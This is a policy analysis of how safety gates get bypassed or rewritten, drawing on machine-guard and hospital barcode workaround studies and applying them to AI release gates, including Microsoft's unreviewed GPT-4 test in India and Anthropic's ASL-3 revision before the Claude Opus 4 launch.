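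If releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one, a retest is accurate enough only if it wrongly clears at most 0.19% of dangerous models, and even this retest isn't nearly that accurate. A developer facing a danger that severe should use the delay to make the model safer instead of trying to show that the alarm was false.

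## Do strict gates get bypassed or rewritten?

There is good evidence from factories and hospitals that people bypass safeguards very often. They mostly do so because the safeguard gets in the way of ordinary work, and a waiver procedure doesn't necessarily fix that. The evidence therefore only partly supports the common argument that banning waivers just hides overrides, because staff who can't get permission to pass a gate will find a way around it or their managers will rewrite it.

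### Guards on machines

Metalworking machines have guards, such as doors that stop the machine when someone opens them. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed 940 people, mostly inspectors and company safety specialists, for Germany's accident insurers. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently or temporarily bypassed nearly 37% of guards. The company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third. Of the reasons respondents gave for the bypassing, 43% were about time, such as working faster or pressure to produce more.

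The insurers, whose association is now called DGUV, also collected details of 202 cases in which someone had defeated a guard. Defeating the guard took 12 minutes on average. Where people had done it to run the machine automatically or to set it up, 30% to 40% of the machines offered no approved way to do the job with the guard working. People using those machines effectively couldn't do the job without breaking a rule against defeating the guard.

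When people bypassed a safety guard for one task, they left it bypassed during normal operation in more than two-thirds of cases. The operators mostly weren't worried, rating the danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2.

A later survey of 839 people, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covers 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that people had defeated guards on 27.2% of machines across all industries, and on 39.6% in wood and metal companies. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first was about guards and the second was about machines. But people clearly still defeat guards, even though manufacturers and employers now have a legal duty to remove the incentives to do so.

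No study seems to have measured what reduces the problem, but people probably defeat safeguards less often when the safeguards are less annoying. In the later survey, about 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors. Only 15% said this of devices like light barriers, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance.

In companies where managers tolerated defeated guards, 33% of machines had them, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Company size may explain part of this difference, since small companies had both more tolerant managers and more defeated guards. About half of all respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated guard.

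### Barcodes in hospitals

Many hospitals require nurses to scan a patient's wristband and the drug's barcode before giving a dose. The computer warns them if the two don't match the prescription. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 kinds of workaround found in a study of five US hospitals. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes, or wore them on their belts, so they could scan the copies instead of the wristbands.

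Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes, most of them mundane. Barcodes were torn or smudged, batteries failed, patients chewed their wristbands and some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. The researchers mainly blame the systems' design and poor fit with nurses' work.

Nurses at these hospitals could override the system by entering a reason, and did so for 10.3% of doses, but they still copied the wristbands. This counts against the claim that bypasses happen because nobody can grant an override. An authorised override helps with an unusual case, but if the scanner is a nuisance with every patient, the nurse will want to avoid it altogether.

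People can work around a gate more often than they use it properly. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports that observers in four Dutch hospitals followed nurses through 5,793 doses and saw at least one workaround of the barcode system in 62.7% of them. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse. An earlier analysis of the same observations, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when there was a workaround. Busy nurses may make more errors anyway, so the workarounds didn't necessarily cause all the extra errors.

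A safeguard can be worth having even if people often ignore it. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports that potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% to 0.3% of doses after a hospital introduced scanning and automated dispensing. The remaining ones all involved drugs that nurses hadn't scanned. The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

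### How much bypassing a gate can survive

Whether a strict gate is worth having depends on how often staff bypass it for dangerous models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict gate catches 95% of the dangerous models that go through it, but staff bypass it for 40% of them. It then catches 57% of dangerous models overall. A milder gate that catches only 80% of those that go through it, but that staff bypass for only 5%, catches 76% overall. The strict gate catches more than the milder one only if staff bypass it for fewer than 20% of dangerous models.

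Nobody has measured these rates for AI gates, but the factory and hospital cases suggest that people are most likely to bypass safeguards they meet often. A nurse scans drugs all day, whereas an AI company launches a major model a few times a year, with many people watching. The AI safeguards most like a machine guard are the ones researchers meet every day, such as restrictions on what a training run can connect to. OpenAI has already complained of the cost and delays caused by its new security standards. A company that imposes such controls should make sure researchers can reasonably do their work under them, and should treat frequent complaints as a warning that someone may soon bypass them.

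A release gate faces a different risk, because the people who want to avoid it may include the company's leaders. They can do so without a waiver mainly by skipping the gate, placing the model outside its scope or changing the rule.

### The test in India

In the best-documented case of a skipped AI gate, Microsoft tested a chatbot with some Bing users in India in late 2022. The chatbot used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released.

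Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, and that certain levels of capability would trigger a review before a model's first release. It listed GPT-4 among the models they had reviewed this way.

Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 after working on safety there, testified at the Musk trial this May that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She didn't think the model had posed a significant risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful, according to AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test*.

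Microsoft didn't initially disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. When The New York Times reported the allegation about the safety board in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company xAI, which may be true but doesn't excuse the missing review.

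It is well established that Microsoft skipped the gate, but not why. Someone may have wanted to avoid a delay, but may equally have assumed that a small test didn't count as a release, or not known about the board. There is no public evidence that the board had refused permission or was likely to. The case is therefore weak evidence that strict gates drive people to bypass them. It is much better evidence that a gate is easy to skip when one company can run the model without the other's help. If Microsoft had needed a digital key from the board to run GPT-4, it couldn't have skipped the gate by accident.

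Skipping the review may also have done harm. Futurism reported that by late November 2022, some testers in India were describing problems like those that embarrassed Microsoft when it launched the chatbot more widely over two months later. A board that had reviewed the test might have asked to see the complaints before the wider launch, though this is speculation.

Campbell's point about precedents seems right, because if a company excuses skipped reviews whenever nothing goes wrong, its staff will learn that reviews are optional. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's expert on nonprofits took a similar view of the GPT-4 Turbo allegation and called such conduct unacceptable even if the model turned out to be safe.

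A company can also keep a gate but leave little time for it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since software can run many tests at once, but human experts can't speed up their work to the same degree. A few days leaves them almost no time to investigate a worrying result.

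### "Not a frontier model"

A company can avoid a gate by arguing that it doesn't apply. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said the model wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with it.

This argument is reasonable if it is true, because a company that has fully tested a powerful model doesn't need to repeat all the work for a weaker one. But outsiders would normally check such a claim by reading the safety report, which is missing. Its absence doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to test GPT-4.1, though critics have good reason to wonder whether it tested the model.

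OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar problem. It covers a new release if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Somebody therefore has to estimate how capable the model is before deciding whether to run the tests that would measure it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, criticised the 2025 version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. An inexpensive solution would be to run a short set of automated tests on every model, however minor, and use the results to decide whether it needs the full set.

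Companies can also use labels such as "preview" and "experimental" to justify publishing safety results late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short document that includes safety results, about three weeks later. In the meantime, it explained that the release was experimental. Goldman and Kahn note that other companies have published their reports months late or not at all.

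A company can learn a lot from previewing a model before a large release, but this justifies fewer tests only if few people can use the preview. The public can misuse an experimental model just as easily as a finished one. Gates should therefore depend on how many people can use a model and what it can do, rather than what the company calls it.

Internal use is the hardest to police because the public may not know that the model exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies and finds that Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Under such a framework, a company could decide that a model was too dangerous to release and keep working on it anyway. OpenAI's Framework covers agents that the company uses only internally, but only if they substantially advance the frontier, which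 is again a matter of judgment.

None of this shows that the companies chose their labels to avoid a gate, since a model labeled experimental may well be experimental. But the person who chooses the label often wants the model launched, so someone else should confirm the label. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about scope, but only if someone raises them.

### A standard that changed eight days before a launch

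On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The standard set the protections against theft that Anthropic required for its more dangerous models. The old version required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic described this as "a minor revision" to a footnote.

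Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the change that week. He pointed out that "sophisticated insiders" now included any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees that was. If it was most of the technical staff, the revision wasn't minor, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account.

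Anthropic's reason, as Greenblatt summarised it, was that stolen weights would contribute little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, such as an amateur using the model to help make a biological weapon. This is plausible for theft by amateurs themselves, who are unlikely to have a spy at Anthropic. Greenblatt replied that others might steal the model because it was valuable, and that it could then spread to anyone.

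The dates are suspicious, but they don't show that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. A company preparing to apply a standard for the first time will look closely at the details and may find mistakes that nobody had noticed. Anthropic could have settled the question by disclosing whether it met the old wording on 14 May. Without that disclosure, outsiders know that the rule became easier shortly before Anthropic had to follow it, but not whether the launch was the reason.

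A month earlier, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion, such as using a model to produce effective propaganda, from the risks it tests for before release. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was sensible because persuasion is hard to test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought it would be troubling if companies played down particular risks just as their models came close to posing them.

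### Is an open amendment better than a bypass?

Defenders of these changes can fairly reply that an amendment is at least public, so outsiders can criticise it quickly. Microsoft's test in India became a public controversy over the safety board only after about a year and a half, whereas Greenblatt could criticise Anthropic's new footnote within days. JPMorgan's traders faced no such criticism when their managers raised their limits in private.

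Criticism sometimes leads a company to clarify its rules, too. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, readers noticed that its threshold for automated AI research could mean either that AI had doubled the pace of progress or only that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. But this also ruled out the reading under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold soonest.

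But Anthropic chose to respond, and companies can ignore their critics. OpenAI drew plenty of criticism within about a day of removing persuasion from its Framework, yet the April 2025 version apparently still applies. A public amendment is therefore better than a secret bypass, but it may be no harder for a determined company to make, and how much protection it offers depends on the amendment procedure.

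Advance notice is probably the most important part. Without something like a 90-day delay for changes that loosen a gate, critics can only object after the company has decided, and the model may launch before anyone has understood the new wording. Someone other than the team waiting to launch should decide which changes count as loosening.

Readers also need to see what changed. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for the May 2025 amendment and for versions 3.1 to 3.3. It didn't list one for version 3.0, which removed the pause pledge and was the most important change. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a list of every commitment the company had dropped or weakened, with a reason for each, would have been more useful.

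Finally, the person who wants a launch shouldn't approve changes to the gate that could block it. All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison include a policy on updates, but outsiders learn little from this about who has to agree. OpenAI's leadership can change the rules for its own launches. Anthropic leaves changes to its board, which is better, but the CEO sits on the board, and the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Giving the trust a veto over changes that loosen a gate would largely fix this.

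Making amendments harder may lead people to stop making them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some of the tasks in its tests of AI autonomy, although one reading of the RSP required it to amend the policy first. It thought the new tasks were better, and may well have been right. If an amendment had required three months and a vote by the trust, staff would have been even more tempted to change the tasks first and amend the policy later.

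If the May 2025 amendment had been delayed by 90 days, the old security standard would have applied until 12 August, almost 12 weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, postpone the launch or use a lawful exception. If its argument about stolen weights was sound, the best answer would have been a temporary waiver, approved by someone independent and expiring when the amendment took effect. Without that option, the company would have had a strong reason to decide that the old wording had never covered those insiders.
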